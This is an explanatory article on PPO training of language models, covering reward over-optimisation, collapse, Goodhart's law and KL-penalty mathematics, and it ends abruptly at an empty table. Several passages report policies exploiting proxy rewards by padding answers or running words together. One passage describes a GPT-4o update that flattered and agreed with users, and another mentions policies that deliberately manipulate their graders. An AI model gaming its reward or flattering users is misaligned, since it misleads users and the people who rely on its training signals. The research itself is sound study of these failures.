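# Over-optimisation and checkpoint selection in unstable PPO training of language models

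## How does PPO train a language model, and what do its training curves show?

Reinforcement learning is a late stage in the training of many language models. The model writes responses to prompts, a scoring program rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that highly rated responses become more likely. The rating may come from a reward model (a second network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two responses people prefer), from another language model that grades the responses, or from a formula. For instance, *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) describes training a small model on four scores: word overlap with a reference answer, similarity of meaning, grades from a language model, and the confidence of a teacher model.

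Ratings like these are proxy rewards, which stand in for the true reward, the quality that the developers want. The two main problems with training on a proxy are over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the proxy reward is still rising, and collapse, in which the proxy reward itself drops abruptly. Researchers who run into either problem often evaluate a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved earlier in the run, instead of the final model. Their results then depend partly on which checkpoint they chose and why.

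Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is a widely used algorithm for this stage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games.

### One step of PPO

In reinforcement learning, the language model is called a policy, written π, and it defines a probability distribution over responses y to a prompt x. Training usually starts from a model that has already learned from example responses, and a frozen copy of that model serves as the reference model, π_ref. A third network, the critic, predicts the reward an unfinished response will eventually receive. With a learned reward model as well, PPO has to coordinate four networks, as Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*.

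At the start of each PPO step, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts. For example, in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an early OpenAI experiment on summarising Reddit posts. They used batches of 512 responses of up to 53 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, and about a million responses in a whole run.

The reward model then gives each response one number, r(x,y), from which the algorithm subtracts a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, wrote the penalised reward in this form:

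R(x,y) = r(x,y) − η log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)]

Here π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities that the current policy and the reference model give to the response. The KL coefficient η, which many papers call β, sets the weight of the penalty. The logarithm is positive when the response is more likely under the policy than under the reference model. Its average over the policy's own responses is the KL divergence between the two, measured in nats, which is zero when the distributions are identical. At 50 nats, a typical response is about 5 × 10²¹ times as probable under the policy as under the reference model, and with η = 0.05 the penalty lowers its reward by 2.5 points.

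Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to keep some variety in the responses and to hold the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their experiments on writing style, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because the human raters judged only style.

In practice the penalty applies token by token, while the reward model's score arrives only at the last token. The algorithm therefore has to work out which tokens deserve credit. It does so by estimating an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things went than the critic expected:

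δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Âₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In these formulas, sₜ is the prompt plus everything written before token t, rₜ is the reward at that token, and V(sₜ) is the critic's prediction. δₜ is the critic's prediction error at token t, and the advantage Âₜ adds up these errors from there to the end of the response. A discount factor γ below 1 would make later rewards count for less, but Huang and colleagues set it to 1, so it has no effect. λ sets how much the estimate relies on the critic. When λ is 0, the estimate uses the reward at one token and the critic's prediction for the rest. When λ is 1, it uses the reward the response actually received, which is noisier. Huang and colleagues set λ to 0.95.

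Last comes the update. PPO changes the policy's weights so as to raise the following quantity, averaged over all tokens in the batch:

min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1−ε, 1+ε) Âₜ ), where ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ) / π_old(aₜ|sₜ)

The sampled token is aₜ, and π_old is the policy that generated the batch. The ratio ρₜ starts at 1 and moves as the weights change, because PPO passes over the same batch several times (four in the summarisation runs). The clip function replaces any ratio outside the interval from 1−ε to 1+ε with the nearer endpoint. Suppose ε = 0.2 and a token with probability 0.10 turned out well. Raising its probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. If the token had turned out badly, lowering its probability would improve the objective only down to 0.08. When a probability has moved in the wrong direction, the minimum in the formula selects the unclipped term, so if the good token's probability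 has fallen to 0.05, the update still pushes it back up.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with no limit on the update. Clipping removes the incentive to leave the interval but does not prevent the policy from leaving it, so *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as an approximation to a true constraint.

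The same passes also train the critic by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the rewards that followed. The updated policy then generates a new batch, and the cycle repeats.

### Two different distances

PPO for language models restrains the policy π in two ways. Clipping restrains its distance from the previous policy, π_old, and the KL penalty, with coefficient η, restrains its distance from the reference model.

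Clipping does not bound total drift, because π_old is updated with every batch. A million responses in batches of 512 make about 1,950 batches, and small changes in the same direction add up over that many. The penalty discourages total drift but sets no fixed limit, so the policy can drift further as long as the gain in proxy reward outweighs the added penalty. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same η but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, and in some experiments they adjusted η during training to move the KL divergence towards a chosen value.

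The distance from the previous policy and the distance from the reference model are easy to confuse in the literature. Schulman and colleagues also tried a "KL penalty" with a coefficient β, but it measured the distance from the previous policy, not from a reference model. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, write PPO's probability ratio with the frozen starting model in the denominator, where the original definition has π_old. The two versions match only at the very start of training. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for a widely used open-source implementation, lists the two distances as separate metrics and warns that they are not the same.

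Some recent training recipes set η to zero, which removes the reference penalty, and control only how far the policy has moved from the version that generated the samples. In *Lecture 10* of an online course on post-training, the researcher Nathan Lambert names several from 2026, mostly for models that use tools over many turns.

### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the critic. The policy generates a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of four responses score 1 and two score 0, their advantages are +1 and −1. Every token in a response gets the same advantage. GRPO puts the KL penalty in the training loss instead of the reward, so the penalty doesn't enter the advantage estimate. *DeepSeekMath*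 used 64 responses per question and a KL coefficient of η = 0.04.

GRPO saves memory because it doesn't need a critic model, but it usually needs many more samples per prompt, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. It may also be less stable. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) cites several search systems in which GRPO runs collapsed abruptly, and notes that PPO tended to be steadier in comparable settings.

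### What a run plots and what it saves

Training software plots several curves during a run, mainly the proxy reward, the KL divergence from the reference model, the response length and the critic's loss.

A reward curve can show either the raw score r(x,y) or the penalised reward R(x,y). If the KL divergence grows fast enough, the penalised reward flattens or falls while the raw score is still rising, so a drop in "reward" is hard to interpret without knowing which one is plotted. KL figures also need care when compared across papers, because Huang and colleagues add up the divergence over a whole response, whereas Haque and colleagues state their target per token.

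None of these curves measures the true reward. Both reward curves contain the proxy's errors. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, and a large move can be an improvement. Lambert shows a run with η = 0 in which the divergence rises and then fluctuates while the reward climbs, and calls this shape healthy. Length describes only the form of a response. The critic's loss measures how well the critic predicts the reward used in training, which it can do very accurately even when that reward is badly flawed. In Zheng and colleagues' basic PPO runs, the training loss settled smoothly and the reward rose, but neither human judges nor GPT-4 found the responses correspondingly better.

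To estimate true quality, researchers need judgements from people or from a model that played no part in the reward. When Hugging Face tested its PPO code this way on the summarisation task, GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's summaries 64.7% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the model before PPO. Such judgements take time or money, so researchers tend to collect them at a few points in a run or only at the end.

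Researchers can examine a model only at the training steps where the software saved a checkpoint, which holds the model's weights and usually the optimiser's internal state so that training can resume. By default, the Hugging Face trainer saves a checkpoint every 500 steps and deletes none of them, but it doesn't evaluate the model during training or reload the best checkpoint at the end. Counting one batch as one step, a run of a million responses would leave three intermediate checkpoints besides the final model. If quality peaked at step 700, the trainer would not have saved that version of the model.

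### Over-optimisation, collapse and run crash

The summarisation experiments of Huang and colleagues contain a clear case of over-optimisation. Two of their runs with a one-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats, which subtracted about 2.5 and 4.25 points from the reward at their η of 0.05. Both still achieved a higher penalised reward. Yet a GPT judge preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time, and the policy had learned to run its words together, as in "Mybestfriendrecentlyblockedmeinsocialmedia". Both runs would have passed the check that Hugging Face recommends to users, which is that the penalised reward should keep rising if training is working.

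Collapse looks quite different on the same plots. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a run on Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, using a variant of GRPO. Within the first 60 steps, the training accuracy and the reward for correct formatting both fell to zero, and the loss and the size of the updates spiked. A second run with the same seeds did not collapse, and the paper reports the results of that run.

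A run crashes when the program stops before its planned end, regardless of the reward at the time. Haque and colleagues traced one cause of crashes in models with under 200 million parameters to the 16-bit number format bfloat16, which keeps too few digits to subtract two nearly equal log-probabilities accurately. The resulting errors pushed probability ratios above a million in the first steps, enough to trigger hardware exceptions. Switching to 32-bit numbers fixed the problem. They also saved a copy of the trainable weights before each update and restored it whenever a value became infinite or undefined. This protects against numerical errors but doesn't stop the policy from getting worse.

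Published descriptions often do not distinguish between these events. A footnote in *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM*, for example, explains "instability" as "abrupt drops in reward and unexpected script crashes before completion". The difference matters when choosing a checkpoint, because the last model saved before a crash may be sound and only undertrained. After a collapse, the reward curve shows roughly where it began, but the curve gives no such indication for over-optimisation. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a field guide to failed training runs, covers collapse and reward-driven failures in separate chapters, and mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

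The word "collapse" also has other uses. Zheng and colleagues use "pattern collapse" for a form of over-optimisation in which a policy settles into a few response patterns that earn unusually high scores. Song and colleagues (2023) use "reward collapse" for a defect of reward models trained on rankings, which end up producing the same distribution of scores for every prompt.

Over-optimisation also differs from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted model has memorised its training examples, so it does well on them and badly on new examples of the same task. According to Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, an over-optimised policy really has become better at earning the proxy reward, but the proxy no longer tracks what people want. The usual test for overfitting, trying the model on prompts held back from training, can therefore miss the problem if the same reward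 model does the scoring, because the policy's high scores may carry over to the new prompts. Overfitting can still contribute to over-optimisation, because a reward model may itself have overfitted the human comparisons it learned from. Lambert lists this among the possible sources of the errors that a policy exploits.

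## What happens to true quality as the proxy reward keeps rising?

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses a large reward model in place of human judges, because human judgements are too costly to collect throughout a run. The true reward, as scored by this model, rose and then fell while the proxy reward kept climbing. Most later work on the subject starts from this set-up.

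### The gold reward model experiment

Gao and colleagues' stand-in for human judgement, which they called the gold reward model, was a 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, an OpenAI project that trained models to follow instructions. They had a policy write pairs of responses to the same prompts, scored every response with the gold model, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

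Gao and colleagues then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter policy with PPO against one proxy at a time and scored its responses with both the proxy and the gold model. They did not use the gold scores in training. They set the KL penalty coefficient η to zero except in runs that tested the penalty. To make the scores comparable, they shifted them so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

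They also tested best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy. The model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. A larger n means more optimisation. The KL divergence from the original model is log n − (n−1)/n, or about 6 nats for n = 1,000.

In one of their examples, a small proxy selects an answer to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 responses it selected "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. Out of 100 it selected an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000 it selected an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. Scores on single questions are this erratic, so the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. The gold model is also only a stand-in for true quality and makes mistakes, such as scoring the pothole above the sponge.

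### The fitted curve

For PPO, Gao and colleagues found that this formula described the gold reward well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL

R is the gain in gold reward over the initial policy, and KL is the divergence from that policy in nats. Of the two fitted constants, α sets how steeply the reward rises and β sets how strongly the curve bends down. Neither is the KL coefficient η. The fitted formula for best-of-n is slightly different, R(d) = d(α − βd).

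The peak of the PPO curve lies where the slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1)

Putting d* back into the formula gives the height of the peak:

R(d*) = d*(α − β(α/β − 1)) = βd*

The gain returns to zero when α = β log d, so d = exp(α/β) = e·d*. Since KL is the square of d, the policy has lost all the quality it gained once its KL divergence reaches e² (about 7.4) times its value at the peak.

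Take the invented values α = 0.7 and β = 0.25. The peak is then at d* = exp(1.8) ≈ 6.05, a KL divergence of about 37 nats, with a gain of 0.25 × 6.05 ≈ 1.51. The rest of the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3.00 | 1.28 |
| 37 | 6.05 | 1.51 |
| 73 | 8.56 | 1.40 |
| 146 | 12.10 | 0.93 |
| 270 | 16.44 | 0.00 |
| 400 | 20.00 | −0.98 |

The top of the curve is fairly flat. A policy that drifts to twice the peak's KL divergence loses only 8% of the maximum gain, and one that drifts to four times the peak's KL divergence loses 39%. These percentages hold for any α and β, because the gain as a fraction of its maximum is x(1 − log x), where x = d/d*.

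The position of the peak is very sensitive to the constants because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. If β were 0.20 instead of 0.25, the peak would move from 37 to 148 nats, and the gain at the peak would rise from 1.51 to 2.44.

Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, KL divergence grew approximately with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the steps. If d grows this way, the curve implies that a run whose true quality peaks at step 1,000 would return to its starting quality at about step 2,700.

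The formula is better supported for best-of-n than for PPO. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues chose it from data up to n = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For PPO, they tried several formulas on their data and kept the one that worked best. They checked that a fit to the low-KL part of each curve extended to the high-KL part, but they had already seen the high-KL part when they chose the formula. The PPO formula also can't be right at the very start of training, where its slope is infinite. Replacing log d with log(1 + d) would fix this, but that version extrapolated much worse. The proxy scores rose roughly linearly with d, but no formula fitted them satisfactorily.

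### The same shape in other experiments

Gao and colleagues used OpenAI's own models, which outsiders could not inspect. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with open models: a 1.4-billion-parameter policy, proxies of up to 1.3 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model. In many runs they also flipped a quarter of the preference labels, roughly the rate at which human annotators disagree. They found the same rise and fall in the gold model's score. They asked one policy, trained for 3,000 PPO steps against a single proxy, for the closest airport to Seattle. It began with the right answer but then added sentence after sentence calling the airport "a major hub", because length had earned proxy reward regardless of content.

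The pattern also appears when current models are trained with language models as graders. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3 models on medical and scientific questions. A cheap model, GPT-4o mini, graded each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria it judged the answer to meet. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o mini and a stronger grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored answers to separate test questions. On the medical questions, the stronger grader's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training grader's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the stronger grader's score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600.

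Yang and colleagues looked for over-optimisation in the direction of the two graders' curves rather than the size of the gap between them, because one grader may just score higher than the other. A fixed bias would shift a grader's whole curve by a constant, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rose. The stronger grader's errors may still have changed as the policy changed, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They also found that the late policy's outputs had settled into template-like answers.

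Over-optimisation can also come from the gap between the preference labels and what people really want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main thing their experiment leaves out, since their gold model both produced the labels and defined true quality. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with almost anything, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert recounts in *Lecture 9* that the training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users as one of its rewards. The update did well on benchmarks and users preferred it in comparison tests, although some expert testers said that it felt off. A gold model trained on the same kind of ratings might well have scored the update highly too.

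### Why the curve turns

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of rational agents, follows Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in separating four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone will get good players on average, but not as good as their height suggests, because height and skill are imperfectly correlated. In the same way, the response with the highest proxy score is likely to be partly good and partly lucky. Suppose the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and both follow a normal distribution. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true reward of a response with proxy score x is then:

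E[X | proxy = x] = E[X] + (x − E[X] − E[Z]) · Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the true reward and the noise both have mean zero and equal variance, a response with a proxy score of 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and one with a score of 6 has an expected true reward of 3. If the noise has three times the variance of the true reward, these figures fall to 1 and 1.5. Noise of this kind flattens the curve, but it can't explain a fall in true reward, because the expected true reward still rises with the proxy score.

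Gao and colleagues explain the fall in true quality mainly by extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes the policy towards responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may have learned that length is good. The policy then writes answers longer than any in those comparisons, and the proxy reward keeps rising even though the extra text no longer helps. Gao and colleagues interpret β mainly as a measure of this effect, and link noise to how far α falls below the slope of the proxy score. This is an interpretation of the fit, since they did not measure the two effects separately.

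Causal Goodhart arises when the proxy relies on a feature that correlates with quality but doesn't cause it. For instance, informative answers tend to be longer, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative. In the data, this effect would look much like noise. Adversarial Goodhart arises when the policy deliberately manipulates the proxy. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to do this, and warned that the fitted curve might break down for models that can.

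The claim that noise only flattens the curve depends on assumptions about the noise. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines proxies with heavy-tailed error, where huge errors are rare but much more common than under a normal distribution. It proves that if the error is instead light-tailed and independent of true quality, and true quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty can raise the true reward without limit. With heavy-tailed error, a policy can reach an enormous proxy reward by producing a few wildly overrated responses, with almost no gain in true reward and very little KL divergence. In a simpler model that keeps only responses above a proxy threshold, raising the threshold under heavy-tailed independent noise eventually brings the average true reward back to its starting value, but not below it.

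Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, and found that their score distributions looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences that the larger model scored too highly. A policy that used the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats but gain only 0.026 in proxy reward. Heavy tails are therefore unlikely to explain the falls in true quality seen with ordinary reward models. Kwa and colleagues add that the other assumption, independence, probably fails in practice.

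That failure is enough to bend the curve down, even when all the noise is normally distributed. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats questions with right and wrong answers. Suppose right answers get a higher proxy score on average, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. With a few samples, the top-scoring answer is usually right. With very many, the extreme scores come from the wrong answers, and accuracy drops. The number of samples at which the wrong answers catch up is roughly

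n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores, for correct (c) and wrong (w) answers. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.25, n* is about 3,000. If the standard deviations differ by 0.5, it is about 7, though the approximation is crude for such small numbers. No response here needs to be unlike the training data. The proxy only has to be less reliable about bad answers than about good ones.

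The effect of proxy errors also depends on where they fall on the quality scale. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the policy that is optimal under a KL penalty with coefficient η. This policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by exp(r/η), where r is the proxy reward, so errors near the top of the scale count exponentially more than errors near the bottom. They consider hypothetical proxies that reverse the order of some responses. When the best responses are reversed, performance looks acceptable at a small KL divergence but deteriorates as the divergence grows. For example, if the proxy reverses the top half of the scale, the response it scores highest is a median one, and a fully optimised policy ends up no better than the reference model. When the proxy ranks only the top 10% correctly and misjudges the rest, the policy still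 comes close to the best possible result at moderate KL.

Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always make true quality rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple example, a proxy that equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but optimising the proxy does no harm because it still ranks every pair of responses correctly. The same paper cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) in which true quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the proxy's errors. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on the tail of the proxy's error distribution.

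### What moves the peak

In their PPO runs, Gao and colleagues could use a single value of α for all the proxy reward models, while β fell smoothly as the models grew. With α fixed, a lower β means that true quality peaks later and higher. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so even a modest reduction in β moves it a long way.

More preference data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did barely better than chance. Training on 8,000 different comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same 2,000 did not improve it.

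Developers cannot reliably use a proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons to predict how much optimisation it can withstand. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with equal validation loss were equally robust, regardless of their size and amount of data. But Coste and colleagues found that validation loss did not predict robustness among five proxies that differed only in their random seeds. In best-of-n sampling, the proxy with the highest validation loss did not over-optimise, while others with lower losses did.

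Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, report a similar mismatch for language models that judge pairs of stories. They used these judges to train policies with online DPO, which learns directly from preferences between fresh pairs of responses, and rated the policies with a 32-billion-parameter gold judge. One judge agreed with the gold judge on 79.2% of held-out pairs after 250 training steps and on 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better policy. It seems that validation accuracy can distinguish good proxies from poor ones when they differ greatly in size or data, but is less useful for comparing proxies that are nearly alike.

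In these experiments, making the judge larger than the policy improved the best gold rating. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judges that gave a verdict without written reasoning, the best rating was 1488 with a 4-billion-parameter judge and 1719 with a 14-billion-parameter one. On the Elo scale used here, a difference of this size means that the higher-rated policy wins about four comparisons in five.

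The size of the policy had much less effect on the peak. Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, trained against the same proxy. The larger policy started from a better position and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same. They had expected a more capable policy to exploit the proxy sooner.

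Yang and colleagues later tested more model sizes with GRPO. Their models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters all over-optimised, but the drop in gold score did not grow or shrink steadily with size. On the medical questions, the gold score averaged over steps 400 to 600 was 3.5, 4.7 and 3.0 points below its peak, from the smallest model to the largest. On the science questions, it was 15.9, 21.6 and 17.1 points below.

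Raychev and colleagues found that true quality peaked earlier for larger policies when the judge wrote out its reasoning before the verdict. The 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion one around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best at the end of training, around step 460. With judges that gave only a verdict, larger policies simply did better. These peaks are measured in training steps, whereas Gao and colleagues measured KL divergence, and a large policy may reach the same divergence in fewer steps. The finding therefore doesn't contradict theirs, but it means that a step count that is safe for a small policy may be too high for a large one.

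### How much optimisation the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, published one in September 2026. If M is the number of preference comparisons and K is the KL budget, the largest KL divergence that the policy may reach, the best achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

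√min(log M, K)

The smaller of log M and K limits how much the policy can improve. While K is smaller, letting the policy move further can improve it. Once K exceeds roughly log M, the policy has no more information to gain from the data, and moving further can only fit it to the proxy's errors.

The proof uses a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the pool is relevant, and the policy must choose one of these responses after seeing the comparisons. Two separate arguments give upper bounds on the policy's expected gain, Δ.

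One argument uses only the KL budget. A standard inequality of information theory gives, for any positive number t,

Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, which gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). Any policy that raises the average reward by more than this must move further from the reference model.

The other argument is based on counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and the data carry no information about any others, so choosing a response that wasn't compared yields only the average reward. At best, then, the policy picks the best of the about 2pM relevant responses that were compared. The expected maximum of N draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most σ√(2 log N). With a small correction for when no relevant response was compared, this gives Δ ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

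Both limits apply, so the smaller one is the effective limit. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to this combined limit. If the M comparisons cover every pair within a group of about √(2M) responses, they give the group's full ranking, and the policy can choose the highest-ranked relevant response. Using √(2M) responses instead of 2M roughly halves the logarithm, so when data are the constraint, the result is lower than the limit by a factor of about √2. Random errors in the labels change the constants but not the form.

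The law implies steeply diminishing returns from more data. Each tenfold increase adds log 10, or 2.3 nats, to the useful KL budget. Ignoring p, going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M from 6.9 to 13.8 but raises the achievable gain by only 41%.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained proxies of each size on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. They then sampled 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy could reach with best-of-N. For the smallest proxies, a straight line in √log M fitted this peak with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. Across all three sizes, the √log M fit had an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 with clean labels. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed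 from the clean ones, R² was around 0.95 to 0.96 for the two smaller sizes.

These fits show that the benefit of data grows about as slowly as a logarithm, but the evidence for the square root is weaker. For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, plain log M fitted practically as well (0.990), and slightly better with noisy labels. For the larger proxies with clean labels, the square root had a small but statistically significant advantage. Because each prompt contributed 300 pairs, the number of prompts grew from 2 to 1,000 as the number of comparisons increased, so some of the benefit may have come from the greater variety of prompts.

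Aouad and colleagues tested best-of-N and policy tilting, but left policy training, including PPO, to future work. Tilting gives each sampled response a weight that rises exponentially with its proxy score, which imitates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty without training the policy. For 300,000 comparisons log M is 12.6, so a KL limit based on the law would be 12.6 nats. That might stop a PPO run long before its peak, because Gao and colleagues found that PPO uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, about ten times as much by Lambert's estimate. Much of PPO's movement evidently changes the responses in ways that affect neither reward. A proxy trained on more data can probably support more optimisation under PPO too, as the law predicts, but the law's number of nats does not carry over.

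### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, with no separate reward model to exploit, but they can still over-optimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used three such methods to train models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare the results with human-written summaries. As the KL divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell. In runs with weak constraints on KL, it peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data.

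Gao and colleagues' PPO formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the form they had used for best-of-n, fitted them about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to the training objective, which depends only on the responses that appear in the comparisons and so doesn't determine how much probability the policy gives to each of the others. Their smallest example has three possible responses, A, B and C, and the data contain two contradictory comparisons between A and B. A policy that chooses A half the time and B half the time minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always chooses C, which doesn't appear in the data.

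The 1-billion-parameter model fared worst, reaching much higher KL divergences than the larger models and over-optimising almost at once. In DPO, the policy's own probabilities also serve as an implicit reward model, so a smaller policy is also a smaller reward model. Gao and colleagues had found that true quality peaks earlier with smaller reward models. The result therefore need not conflict with the finding that policy size hardly matters under PPO.

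## What does the KL coefficient do to reward growth and over-optimisation?

The KL coefficient η is developers' most direct control over how far a policy moves from the reference model. A smaller η lets the proxy reward grow further. Whether the true reward also grows depends on the proxy's errors, which the penalty doesn't measure.

### The policy that training aims for

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

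J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − η Σ π(y) log[π(y) / π_ref(y)]

where the sums run over all possible responses y. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces this objective to optimal control theory, from which Ziegler and others adopted it for language models. The best policy has a closed form. Each reference probability is multiplied by exp(r(y)/η), and the results are divided by their total, Z, so that they add up to one:

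π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/η)

To see why this is the optimum, take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = η log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] + η log Z. Putting this into J makes the reference terms cancel and leaves

J(π) = η log Z − η KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is largest when π equals π*. PPO applies the penalty token by token, but the result still holds because, without discounting, the expected token-level divergences add up to the divergence over whole responses (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*).

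The KL coefficient η sets how strongly a difference in reward changes the odds between two responses. If one response scores a point higher than the other, its odds rise by a factor of exp(1/η), which is 2.7 at η = 1, 7.4 at η = 0.5 and about 22,000 at η = 0.1. Only the ratio r/η matters, so doubling all the reward model's scores has the same effect as halving η, and values of η from papers with differently scaled rewards are not comparable.

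Differentiating with respect to 1/η shows what happens as the penalty weakens:

- The mean proxy reward changes at the rate Var(r).
- The KL divergence changes at the rate Var(r)/η.
- The mean true reward changes at the rate Cov(r, true reward).

The variance and covariance are taken over the responses of π*. A variance can't be negative, so a smaller η never lowers the proxy reward or the drift. Dividing the first rate by the second shows that, at the optimum, proxy reward rises by η points per extra nat of drift. The covariance can be negative, so weakening the penalty improves true quality only while the policy's responses with higher proxy reward also tend to have higher true quality.

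### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is mediocre, B is good, and C is a rare, bad response that the proxy scores too highly.

| Response | Reference probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.29 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0.01 | 3 | −2 |

At η = 1, the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 1, 2.72 and 20.1, which gives 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. Dividing by their total of 1.69 gives the probabilities 0.41, 0.47 and 0.12. The same calculation for other values of η gives these optimal policies:

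| η | P(A) | P(B) | P(C) | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
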